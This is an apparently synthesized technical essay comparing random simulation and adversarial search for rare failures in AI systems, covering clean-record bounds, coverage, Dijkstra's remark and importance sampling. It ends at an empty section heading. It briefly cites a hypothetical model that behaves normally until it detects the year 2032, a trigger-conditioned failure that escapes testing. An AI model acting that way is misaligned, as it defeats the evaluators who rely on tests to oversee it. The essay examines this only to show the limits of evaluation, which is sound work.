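# Adversarial search and random simulation for rare failures in AI systems: what each can guarantee

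## Rare failures and what a test can promise about them

An AI system can fail so rarely that even a large test finds no failures. Testers have two main ways to look for such failures. Random simulation, also called Monte Carlo testing, independently samples situations the system will meet in use, runs the system on them, and counts the failures. Adversarial search picks situations that seem likely to make the system fail, and usually uses the result of each run to choose the next. Search often finds failures in far fewer runs, but that doesn't determine what a tester can claim afterwards, especially if it finds none.

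Failures this rare do occur in practice. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it still fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A random test of 10,000 attempts would have missed this failure about nine times in ten.

### The terms

The *system under test* is the AI system that the tester is checking for failures, together with its environment. The definition includes the environment because most failures involve it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a rule that a car must not hit pedestrians, which concerns the pedestrians as well as the car. The *input space* is the set of situations or prompts that the tester has defined as possible tests. The *operating distribution* is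 how often each input occurs in real use, or the tester's model of this.

A *failure* is an event that the tester has specified as bad, and the *failure check* is whatever decides if a run contained one. For a physical system, the check can be a measurement. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) tests an automatic emergency brake against the rule that the distance to the obstacle must stay above a threshold throughout the simulation. For language models, the check is often another model, which can make errors too. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of AI meeting assistants, calibrated its evaluator against judges from a different developer because the search agents and the strongest assistant came from the same model family.

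The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that one run drawn from the operating distribution ends in the specified failure. Uesato and colleagues write it as p = E[c(X, Z)]. Here X is an input from the operating distribution, Z stands for all the randomness that the tester cannot control, and c is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. When the input space is finite this comes to

p = Σ P(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x,

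where P(x) is how often input x occurs in use and f(x) is the chance that the system fails on it.

Uesato and colleagues distinguish two tasks, failure search and risk estimation. Failure search means finding out whether a failure exists, that is, whether f(x) is above zero anywhere, and it can stop at the first failing run. Risk estimation means estimating p, how often failures occur in use, to within a stated factor. Corso and colleagues put a third task between these two, finding the most likely failure.

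### A braking system with twenty bad inputs

One example is a car that should brake by itself when a pedestrian steps into the road. In a simulator, the tester varies the car's speed (40 values), its distance from the pedestrian (50 values, all leaving enough room to stop), the street lighting (10 levels) and the pedestrian's clothing (5 kinds). That makes 40 × 50 × 10 × 5 = 100,000 inputs. The simulator always gives the same result for the same input, and the check reports a failure when the car touches the pedestrian.

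Unknown to the tester, the car fails on 20 of these inputs. In all of them, the pedestrian wears reflective strips, the road is unlit, and the speeds and distances form a small block of four speeds by five distances. One input in 5,000 fails, but such encounters are uncommon, so the operating distribution gives the 20 inputs a combined probability, p, of one in a million.

*Random simulation* draws, say, 100,000 runs from the operating distribution. These runs repeat common inputs many times and miss many rare ones. If the probability of failure per run, p, is one in a million, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and about nine such tests in ten find none. After a test with no failures, the tester can report an upper limit on p at some level of confidence (the next section gives the formula), but still doesn't know whether any failing input exists.

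*Adversarial search* would score each run by the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, then try variations on the runs with the smallest gaps. Dreossi and colleagues use a score of this kind, called robustness, which is positive while the rule holds and shrinks as the run comes closer to breaking it. If the gap narrows steadily around the failing block, a few hundred runs may be enough to find a failure. The tester can then report one exact combination of speed, distance, light and clothing at which the car hits someone. Because the search favors runs with small gaps, it gives no figure for p, though reweighting the runs afterwards can supply one. If the search stops after 5,000 runs without finding a failure, the tester can report only that it found none.

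*Exhaustive enumeration* would run each of the 100,000 inputs once. It would find all 20 failures, and adding up their probabilities under the operating distribution would give p exactly. Here it takes no more computation than the random test, which will probably find nothing, but few real input spaces are small enough to enumerate. If the simulator were random, an input that passed once could also fail on another run.

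The failure probability p can also change after the test, even if the software stays the same. If the car moves to a place where road crews work at night, it might encounter reflective strips a thousand times as often, and p would rise to one in a thousand. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme case of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random simulation with this year's inputs would put its failure probability at about zero, which would be correct for this year.

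### Three meanings of coverage

A *coverage guarantee* is a proved statement about what testing has not missed. "Coverage" has at least three meanings. It can mean that the tester has run every input. It can mean that the tester has accounted for all but a bounded share of the probability, so that unexamined inputs come up in at most, say, one in 100,000 uses. Or it can mean that the tester has found every *failure mode*, which is a group of failing inputs with the same cause. The braking car's 20 bad inputs are a single failure mode.

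Testing every input in the grid provides all three. Suppose instead that the tester runs only the 70,000 most common inputs, that the other 30,000 together make up 1 in 100,000 of real use, and that every run passes. The tester has proved that p is at most 1 in 100,000, which may be all a regulator wants. But the car's only failure mode is among the 30,000 untested inputs.

An adversarial search that hits one of the 20 after 300 runs ends up in the opposite position. It has found every failure mode the car has, but 99.7% of the inputs and nearly all of the probability remain unexamined. The tester can't know or guarantee that failure-mode coverage is complete, because those 300 runs don't rule out a second fault elsewhere.

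Which meaning matters depends on the decision. For releasing software, *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) argues for the share of probability, because ten bugs behind an obscure settings menu will trouble fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. The paper estimates the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the number of reports. It calls this a conservative upper bound, but proves only that the estimate is high enough on average over many repeated tests. A single test can fall short. In the paper's simulation, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate reached the true value in only 53% of samples. When failures are rare, it usually falls short. Applied to 100,000 random runs of the braking car, the estimate would be zero about nine times in ten, even though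 the fault was still there.

The probability a tester bounds also depends on where the test inputs come from. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug. If a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs, supplies the inputs, that probability describes the fuzzer's chance of finding a bug. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that how often a fuzzer finds a bug has no particular relation to how often a user will.

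*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) offers a less demanding target than finding every failure mode. Each failing region that testing has not yet hit adds a severity weight to a score. If one random test hits region j with probability q, k independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k, and the expected score is the weighted sum of these terms over all regions. For the braking car, with a weight of 1 on its one region, 100,000 random tests still leave an expected score of about 0.9. The calculation needs a list of regions with a probability for each, so a fault that nobody has listed adds nothing to the score.

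Simulation engineers also measure how evenly their tests fill the input space. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball containing no test point. Such measures are a rough substitute for testing every input, because a set of tests can look well spread and still have a gap the size of the failing block.

### Finding a failure and finding none

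Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a hardware multiplier whose 2^54 possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years to try. Any sample small enough to run might miss whole classes of critical cases.

The first half of the remark is easy to defend. One simulated collision proves that the simulated car can collide, and anyone with the input can run it again. How the tester came by the input makes no difference. (Whether the real car would do the same depends on the simulator.)

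Suppose a second car is identical to the first except that it brakes properly on the 20 bad inputs. Any test that misses those 20 gives the same results for both cars, so no analysis of the results can tell the cars apart. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) contains a proof of this kind for programs that a language model writes to imitate the rules of an environment. If the random sample misses a rare rule, no learner can recover it from that sample.

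A clean result therefore has to be combined with an assumption. Random simulation requires a fairly modest one, that the runs are independent draws from the true operating distribution. Under that assumption, a long clean record makes a high p implausible, which is why Corso and colleagues can write that confidence in a system grows with further sampling. But it never shows that p is zero. In the example, the sound car is certain to have a clean record over 100,000 runs and the faulty one is about 90% likely to, so a clean record is very weak evidence that a car is sound.

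Drawing a conclusion from an unsuccessful adversarial search requires the further assumption that the search would have found a failure if one existed. This might hold, for instance, because danger rises gradually towards a failing region. In the braking car example, danger may not rise gradually, because clothing is a category with nothing between a black jacket and reflective strips, and the gaps at inputs next to a failure can look normal.

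Real systems do behave like this. When Dreossi and colleagues tested an image classifier on 1,000 road pictures, varying a car's position and the brightness, they found an isolated error in the middle of a cluster of correct answers. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports a similar case from a test track. IIHS drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road. With the dummy in white and the headlights on low beam, a Honda CR-V did not slow on an unlit road, but it cut its speed by 95% under 10 lux of street lighting and by only 62% under 20 lux. Assuming that more light means less danger would steer a search away from the weaker braking at 20 lux.

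Even a successful search may find only some of the failures. The usual search methods cover a limited portion of them, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method that looks for likely failures of different kinds.

The field sometimes calls a system safe when a search has found no failures, although that doesn't prove there are none. In the survey by Corso and colleagues, a system counts as safe if no failure has turned up after "adequate exploration", so the definition depends on what counts as adequate. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a similar definition for ships, but also states that searching for counterexamples gives no formal proof of correctness.

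The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some exceptions to Dijkstra's remark. A tester can run every input if there are few enough. A tester can also sort the inputs into classes, prove that success on one member of a class implies success on the rest, and test one member of each. If someone could prove that the braking software ignores clothing, 20,000 runs would establish as much as 100,000. But such a proof requires looking inside the system, and Dreossi and colleagues do not expect anyone to prove correctness for the learned systems they study.

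### What the tester wrote down

Even running all 100,000 inputs would have found nothing if the tester had left reflective strips off the list of clothes. Something similar happened with real cars. The dummy in the standard IIHS test wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and the Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version. When researchers added reflective strips to the dummy's limbs, a Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial but one. The CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all under any of the three lighting conditions, a failure that more runs with the standard dummy would never have exposed.

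A better average does not rule out rare failures. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes tests by the American motoring association AAA in which the share of night-time pedestrian collisions that cars avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. But high-visibility clothing had mixed effects at night, improving avoidance in some cases and causing a complete loss of detection in others.

The failure check limits a guarantee in the same way. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* stresses that even a mathematical proof establishes only that a program conforms to its specification, which can be wrong. The braking example counts a failure when the car touches the pedestrian, while an example in Dreossi and colleagues requires more than five metres of clearance. A car that regularly stops with one metre to spare passes the first check and fails the second, so the same runs can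 give a p near zero or near one. A check that measures only the gap to the pedestrian will also pass a car that brakes hard for shadows with a lorry close behind it.

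## What random simulation proves

A random test that finds no failures supports an upper limit on the failure probability p, and a short calculation gives that limit.

### The limit from a clean record

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the value at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

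p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

After n clean runs, the tester can report with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n, because a higher p would give less than a 5% chance of n clean runs. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) A limit of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. For the braking car, 100,000 clean runs support a limit of 3 in 100,000, which is correct but thirty times the car's actual p.

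The 95% means that a tester who always uses this procedure will report too low a limit at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular car has a 95% chance of being under the limit. Calculating that chance requires a view, formed before the test, of how likely different values of p are.

The test is also hard to pass. A system whose p is exactly one in a million has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3 million runs. A system needs a p of about one in 28 million to have a 90% chance of completing those runs without a failure.

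The best-known use of this formula is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They treated each mile as one run and calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the answer is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives only about 4 million miles.

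A single death weakens the result considerably. Under Kalra and Paddock's general formula for tests with failures, 275 million miles with one death support a limit no lower than 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. A test planned from the start to allow one death would have to run for about 435 million miles.

### Measuring p instead of limiting it

Sometimes the tester needs an actual estimate of p, for instance to compare two versions of a system. The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by n. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(np) when p is small. To bring the relative error down to r, the tester needs

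n ≈ 1/(p r²) runs.

Estimating a failure probability of p = 1/100,000 with a relative standard error of r = 10% takes 10 million runs, which will contain about 100 failures. With that standard error, the estimate lands within 10% of the true value only about two times in three. Getting that close 95% of the time takes about 38 million runs. Setting an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 takes only 300,000 runs, provided none of them fails.

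The number of failures the tester has to see, 1/r², depends only on the precision, so rarer failures need proportionally more runs. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and cause 96 deaths, which would take their 100 cars about 400 years. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther. Importance sampling, the subject of the next section, can reduce the number of runs needed.

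### No knowledge of the system needed

Neither formula contains the number of possible inputs. The braking car has 100,000 possible inputs, and a chatbot that takes prompts of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470, but 3 million runs without a failure put the same limit on p for both.

The tester also doesn't need a theory of how the system works or where it is likely to fail. The limit covers all failures together, including kinds nobody had thought of, as long as the failure check would detect them. Randomness inside the system, which undermines exhaustive enumeration, doesn't invalidate the limit, because p already averages over it.

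### When the limit stops holding

The derivation multiplies probabilities, so it needs independent runs. Suppose a tester records 3,000 journeys and replays each one 1,000 times in a simulator that always gives the same result. The tester has 3 million runs but only 3,000 independent draws, so the limit on the failure rate is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Less extreme dependence, such as testing a car for a month in the same weather, is harder to spot.

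The draws must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will meet in operation. Suppose only one input causes a failure, and it comes up once in 10 million runs. There is then about a 74% chance that three million runs will all be clean, in which case the tester correctly reports that p is at most one in a million. If that input later becomes 1,000 times as common, p rises to one in 10,000, which is 100 times the reported limit.

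If the tester knows that no input will become more than w times as common, part of the guarantee survives. Writing P′ for the new distribution and p′ for the new failure probability,

p′ = Σ P′(x) · f(x) ≤ w · Σ P(x) · f(x) = w · p,

so the limit after n clean runs becomes 3w/n. With w = 1,000, keeping p′ below one in a million takes 3 billion clean runs. If an input could not occur in the test at all, no finite w exists and no number of runs will help. Hilton's model that misbehaves only once it detects the year 2032 is a case of this.

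Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

A check that misses some failures raises the limit on the failure rate p. If the check catches a share s of failures, n runs with no detected failures limit s · p to 3/n, so the limit on p is 3/(sn). A check that catches half the failures doubles the limit. If the check misses one kind of failure completely, the test gives no information about that kind, however many runs pass.

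Finally, the system has to stay the same. Testers usually want to fix the failures they find, but Littlewood and Strigini object to counting the earlier clean runs as evidence for the repaired version, because a fix can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the system. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the new version for a long time without failure. This is a bigger problem for learned systems, because retraining a neural network can change its behavior on any input.

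### Random against systematic testing

The 3/n formula shows how much random testing is needed, but not whether another method would take less effort. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), Böhme and Paul compared random testing with systematic testing, which analyzes the program (its source code, for instance) before choosing each test. They asked how long this analysis can take before random testing becomes the faster method.

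The model divides a finite input space into k groups. Either every input in a group fails or none does, so one test is enough to check the whole group. Random testing picks inputs uniformly, takes one unit of time per test, and often lands in groups it has already tried. Systematic testing is idealized so that each test hits a new group, chosen at random from those left, but takes c units of time. The goal is to reach groups that together contain a share x of all inputs.

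After n units of time, the systematic tester has covered an expected share n/(ck) of the inputs. Random testing has covered

1 − Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)^n, summed over all groups i,

where sᵢ is the share of inputs in group i. So the systematic tester advances at a steady rate, while random testing starts fast and slows down. With 100 equal groups and c = 2, random testing has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time and the systematic tester 40%. They draw level at 80% after 160 units, and from there the systematic tester leads.

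Böhme and Paul then look for the grouping most favorable to the systematic tester, and conclude that random testing reaches x sooner on average whenever c is greater than about

1/(e · x · (1 − x)), for x of at least 63%,

where e is 2.718. For x = 90% this is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 to be worth it. The allowance rises quickly with the target, to about 37 times the cost of a random test at 99% and about 370,000 times at 99.9999%. It is only a ceiling, though. With equal groups the true break-even point at 99% is 4.65.

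Böhme and Paul call x the "degree of confidence", but it is unrelated to the 95% above. In the braking car example, the inputs fall into two groups, the 20 that fail and the 99,980 that don't, so a single passing run on a sunny street gives 99.98% "confidence". Yet the tester, who doesn't know the groups, has learned almost nothing. The ideal systematic tester would find the fault in at most two tests, because the model assumes it knows the boundaries of the groups and lacks only the knowledge of which ones fail.

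Some of the assumptions make the result stronger. Real systematic methods try some groups repeatedly and miss others, so if the ideal version is too slow, they will be too. Other assumptions limit where the result applies. The model assumes repeatable results, a perfect failure check and a constant c. Its x is a share of inputs, which can be very different from a share of use. It also leaves out methods that look for just one failing input, on the grounds that when such a search fails, it gives no confidence that errors are absent. That excludes most adversarial search, so the theorem can't show that random simulation beats it.

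When the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, the ceiling on c depends on the number of groups and the size of the smallest failing group. The paper's example is a program with a million paths, the rarest of which a random test hits once in 100 million tries. If the goal is to exercise as many paths as possible in one hour, and each random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic tool is better only if each of its tests takes less than about a second.

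The journal version, *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015), adds a combined strategy that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing when the expected wait for the next new group exceeds c. With equal groups, the switch comes once random testing has reached a share 1 − 1/c of them, which is 90% if a systematic test takes ten times as long as a random one. In 24,000 simulation experiments, the combined strategy did about as well as the better of the two methods, or improved on it. In the simulations, systematic testing could also take much longer per test and still compete with random testing when the input space had a few huge groups and very many tiny ones, because random tests keep landing in the huge groups. Input spaces with rare failures tend to have this structure.

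A later paper, *STADS* (2018), points out that this kind of probabilistic analysis assumes the underlying process and calculates what will happen. A tester must work in the opposite direction, inferring the process from observed results. The 3/n limit is an inference of this second kind.

### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, the 3/n bound demands more testing than is practical. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even that rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system.

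Butler and Finelli of NASA made the same case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

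They also examine two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The most favorable of the six programs they analyze would take 45,000 years.

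The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem.

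Littlewood and Strigini explain why fixing bugs has diminishing returns. Frequent faults show up first, so those that remain are rarer, and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A good record with earlier products also provides limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

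These arguments apply to testing at roughly the speed of real use. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If a system takes one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their target is 1.3 years. At one input a month, it is 16 days. They set such systems aside because they were studying real-time systems, and these usually don't count as real-time. Computing has become much cheaper since. Ten thousand computers, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would complete Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours in about six weeks.

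In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier argument and accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the failure check are completely trustworthy. If a simulator gives a failure limit of one in a billion, that limit is worth little when there is a one in a hundred chance that the simulator is wrong in some way that matters. They also correct a common reading of their earlier paper, which other writers cite for a fixed barrier to testing, often at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini never proposed such a barrier. How far testing can go depends on the system and on the tester's resources.

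Practice remains divided on probabilistic testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it at the standard's most demanding level, though another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating the reliability required at that level this way is very difficult. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

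### Starting with other evidence

The 3/n limit doesn't take into account what the tester knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis treats the failure rate as uncertain, starts from a stated belief about it (the prior), and updates that belief with the results. Littlewood and Strigini preferred this approach, but it still did not make very high reliability possible to establish by testing alone. For an observer who starts with no information, a system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. That observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of lasting another billion. A tester who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe that claim before the test.

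A more hopeful answer comes from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, who rework the RAND calculation. They ask the tester for only a partial prior, namely a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε. In their example ε is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Support for θ could come from simulation, or from verifying a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion. After a clean record, the worst case is that the car either just meets the goal, with probability θ, or is just worse than the limit L that the tester wants to show. Applying Bayes' theorem to those two possibilities and asking for 95% confidence gives

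n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (L − ε),

where 19 is 0.95/0.05. With L at the human death rate, a tester who starts 90% sure needs 69 million clean miles instead of RAND's 275 million. One who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million. The two methods ask for about the same distance when θ is near 50%, and at θ = 95% the formula gives zero miles.

As that last case shows, the method saves miles by using prior evidence in their place, so the conclusion is only as good as the argument for θ. No amount of failure-free driving can support a limit below ε. A failure also greatly increases the mileage required. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles even with θ at 90%, against 243 million in the classical calculation they compare it with.

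The method also applies to a car that moves to a new city, or gets new software, after 69 million clean miles. If the tester is certain that the change did not make the car less safe, the car needs no more test driving. At 99% certainty it must drive another 19 million clean miles. At 80% it must drive about 170 million, far more than in the original test. This is because the tester's strong belief that the car meets the goal was formed for the car before the change, and it carries over only as far as the tester trusts that the change did not make the car less safe.

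## Turning adversarial search into a measurement of failure rates

An adversarial search runs the system mostly on inputs that look dangerous, so the share of its runs that fail is usually much higher than p. Importance sampling corrects for this by counting a failure as less than one failure if the test draws its input more often than real use would. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the use of this method for small probabilities to work on nuclear shielding in 1950.

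### Weighting the failures

The tester draws inputs from a *proposal distribution*, Q, instead of the operating distribution, P. After each run the tester records C = 1 for a failure and C = 0 for a pass, and multiplies it by the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

If the test draws an input 50 times as often as real use, a failure on it counts as one-fiftieth. The estimate of p is the average over all n runs:

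p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xₜ) · Cₜ.

On any one run, the tester draws input x with probability Q(x), the system fails on it with probability f(x), and the failure counts as P(x)/Q(x). The expected result is therefore

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x) = Σ P(x) · f(x) = p.

Because Q cancels, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated tests is p. But Q cancels only where it is above zero, so if the proposal can never draw some input, the sum omits that input's share of p. The proposal must therefore have some chance of drawing every input that occurs in use and can cause a failure.

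### The best proposal

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. Since C is always 0 or 1, C² = C, and the variance of the estimate works out as

Var(p̂) = (1/n) · [ Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) − p² ].

With Q = P the sum is just p, which gives the p(1 − p)/n of random simulation. To find the proposal that makes the sum as small as possible, Uesato and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because the probabilities Q(x) add up to 1, it gives

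Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) ≥ ( Σ P(x) √f(x) )²,

and the two sides are equal only when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x). The best proposal therefore draws each input in proportion to how often it occurs in use, times the square root of its chance of failure.

If every input either always fails or never does, f(x) is 0 or 1, so √f(x) equals f(x) and the best proposal draws only failing inputs. Every run then fails with a weight of exactly p, so a single run gives p. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls this proposal "perfect, but unattainable", because the tester would have to know p to construct it.

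When inputs fail only some of the time, the square root makes the best proposal favor failure-prone inputs less strongly than their failure rates would suggest. Suppose two inputs are equally common in use, but one fails once in 100 runs and the other once in a million. The first fails 10,000 times as often, but the best proposal draws it only 100 times as often. A proposal that drew it 10,000 times as often would run the safer input so rarely that each failure there would carry a very large weight.

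In practice the tester doesn't know f and has to estimate it. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict each input's chance of failure, draw inputs from the operating distribution, and keep each one with a probability equal to the square root of the prediction. They run the system only on the inputs they keep. This saves effort when drawing an input takes much less work than running the system. Poor predictions make the estimated failure rate noisier but don't bias it, provided that the predictions stay above zero.

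### An example with two regions

Suppose 1% of a system's runs in use have inputs from region A, where it fails once in 1,000 runs. It never fails elsewhere, so its overall failure probability p is 1 in 100,000. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes 10 million random runs. If the tester instead draws 90% of tests from A and weights each failure there by 0.01/0.9, or 1/90, about 111,000 runs give the same precision. Both methods need about 100 failures, which the tester finds in one-ninetieth as many runs by concentrating on A.

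Now suppose the system also fails once in a million runs on the rest of the input space. Those inputs are 1,000 times safer than A but get 99 times as much use, so they produce about 9% of all failures. The test draws them only about a tenth as often as real use does, so each failure there has a weight of 9.9, which is 891 times the weight of a failure in A. These failures account for 99% of the variance, and the same proposal is now only about 1.1 times better than random simulation.

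The square-root rule gives A a score of 0.01 × √0.001 = 0.000316 and the rest a score of 0.99 × √0.000001 = 0.00099. The best proposal therefore sends about 24% of tests to A and needs about 6.4 times fewer runs than random simulation. The table gives the runs needed for a 10% relative standard error.

| Share of tests sent to A | If the rest never fails | If the rest fails once in a million |
|---|---|---|
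| 1% (random simulation) | 10 million | 9.1 million |
| 24% | 413,000 | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 200,000 | 1.8 million |
| 90% | 111,000 | 8.2 million |
| 100% | 100,000 | no number is enough |

Sending every test to A misses the other 9% of failures, so the estimate converges to a value 9% too low. The test results don't show this error, because they would look the same if everything outside A were safe.

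The 90% proposal can mislead in nearly the same way. A tester who believes the system is safe outside A might stop after 111,000 runs, of which only 11,100 fall outside A. About 99 times in 100, none of those 11,100 runs fails, and the tester reports an estimate of p that is typically 9% too low, with an apparent error of 10%. About 1 time in 100, a single failure with a weight of 9.9 pushes the estimate to about nine times the true value. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that its average over all such tests is correct. Hesterberg recommends checking the weights, for instance that they average about 1, but this test would pass that check.

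An error of 9% is harmless, but the same mechanism can produce much larger ones. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, analyze a system whose input follows a standard normal distribution and which fails when the input is far enough from zero in either direction. The proposal is a normal distribution centered on one of the two thresholds. If the system fails above 4 and below −3, for example, about 98% of failures are below −3. A proposal centered on 4 can draw such values, so the estimate is unbiased, but it does so only about once in 800 billion draws. Any test of practical size will give a p of about 3 in 100,000 when the true figure is about 140 in 100,000. Arief and colleagues prove that the apparent error will probably be small as well, so the tester has no reason to doubt the estimate.

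A proposal that produces more failures does not always give a better estimate. Owen simulated a software project with ten tasks of random length, where failure meant taking more than 70 days. Making every task four times as long on average gave a single run out of 10,000 about 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, this gave an estimated failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000, with a variance about 1,200 times smaller than with random simulation.

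### Two safeguards

Hesterberg's remedy is to mix ordinary random draws into the proposal. If a share λ of the tests comes from the operating distribution and the rest from an adversarial proposal Q₀, then

Q(x) = λ P(x) + (1 − λ) Q₀(x).

Q(x) is now at least λP(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. The sum in the variance formula therefore can't exceed p/λ, so the test needs at most about 1/λ times as many runs as random simulation. Hesterberg usually sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models by mixing the model under test with a deliberately less safe version of it.

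In the two-region example, a tester who would have sent every test to A can instead send half there and draw the other half at random. The estimate then includes the 9% of failures outside A, and the test needs about five times fewer runs than random simulation, close to the best possible factor of 6.4. If there turn out to be no failures outside A, mixing cuts the saving from 100-fold to about 50-fold. If there are failures outside A, drawing only a tenth of the tests at random (λ = 0.1) gives a saving of only about 1.1-fold, so a tester who is unsure of the adversarial proposal should choose a larger λ.

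The estimate is more accurate when each input's weight uses the whole mixture Q(x), whichever part the input came from. Owen notes that using only that part's own distribution raises the variance. Drawing exactly λn ordinary inputs, instead of choosing at random each time which part to draw from, also improves accuracy.

A mixture can also have a separate part for each known way of failing. Hesterberg applied mixtures to an electric utility that had about a 0.3% chance of running out of oil during a three-month winter. Half the runs were ordinary, and the other half pushed all three months towards a shortage. This was about 12 times as efficient as random simulation for estimating the probability. Replacing the second half with seven parts, one for every combination of months that could cause a shortage, made it 55 times as efficient. It helped that there were only seven combinations and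 that Hesterberg could list them. Owen points out that such a mixture covers only the failure modes the tester knows of.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random simulation and importance sampling side by side as another safeguard. If the random runs turn up several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those runs, and otherwise uses the importance-sampling estimate. This takes at most about twice the effort of random simulation alone, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. When the random runs find few or no failures, the tester must rely on importance sampling, which may have missed a region where the system fails.

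### Learning the proposal during the test

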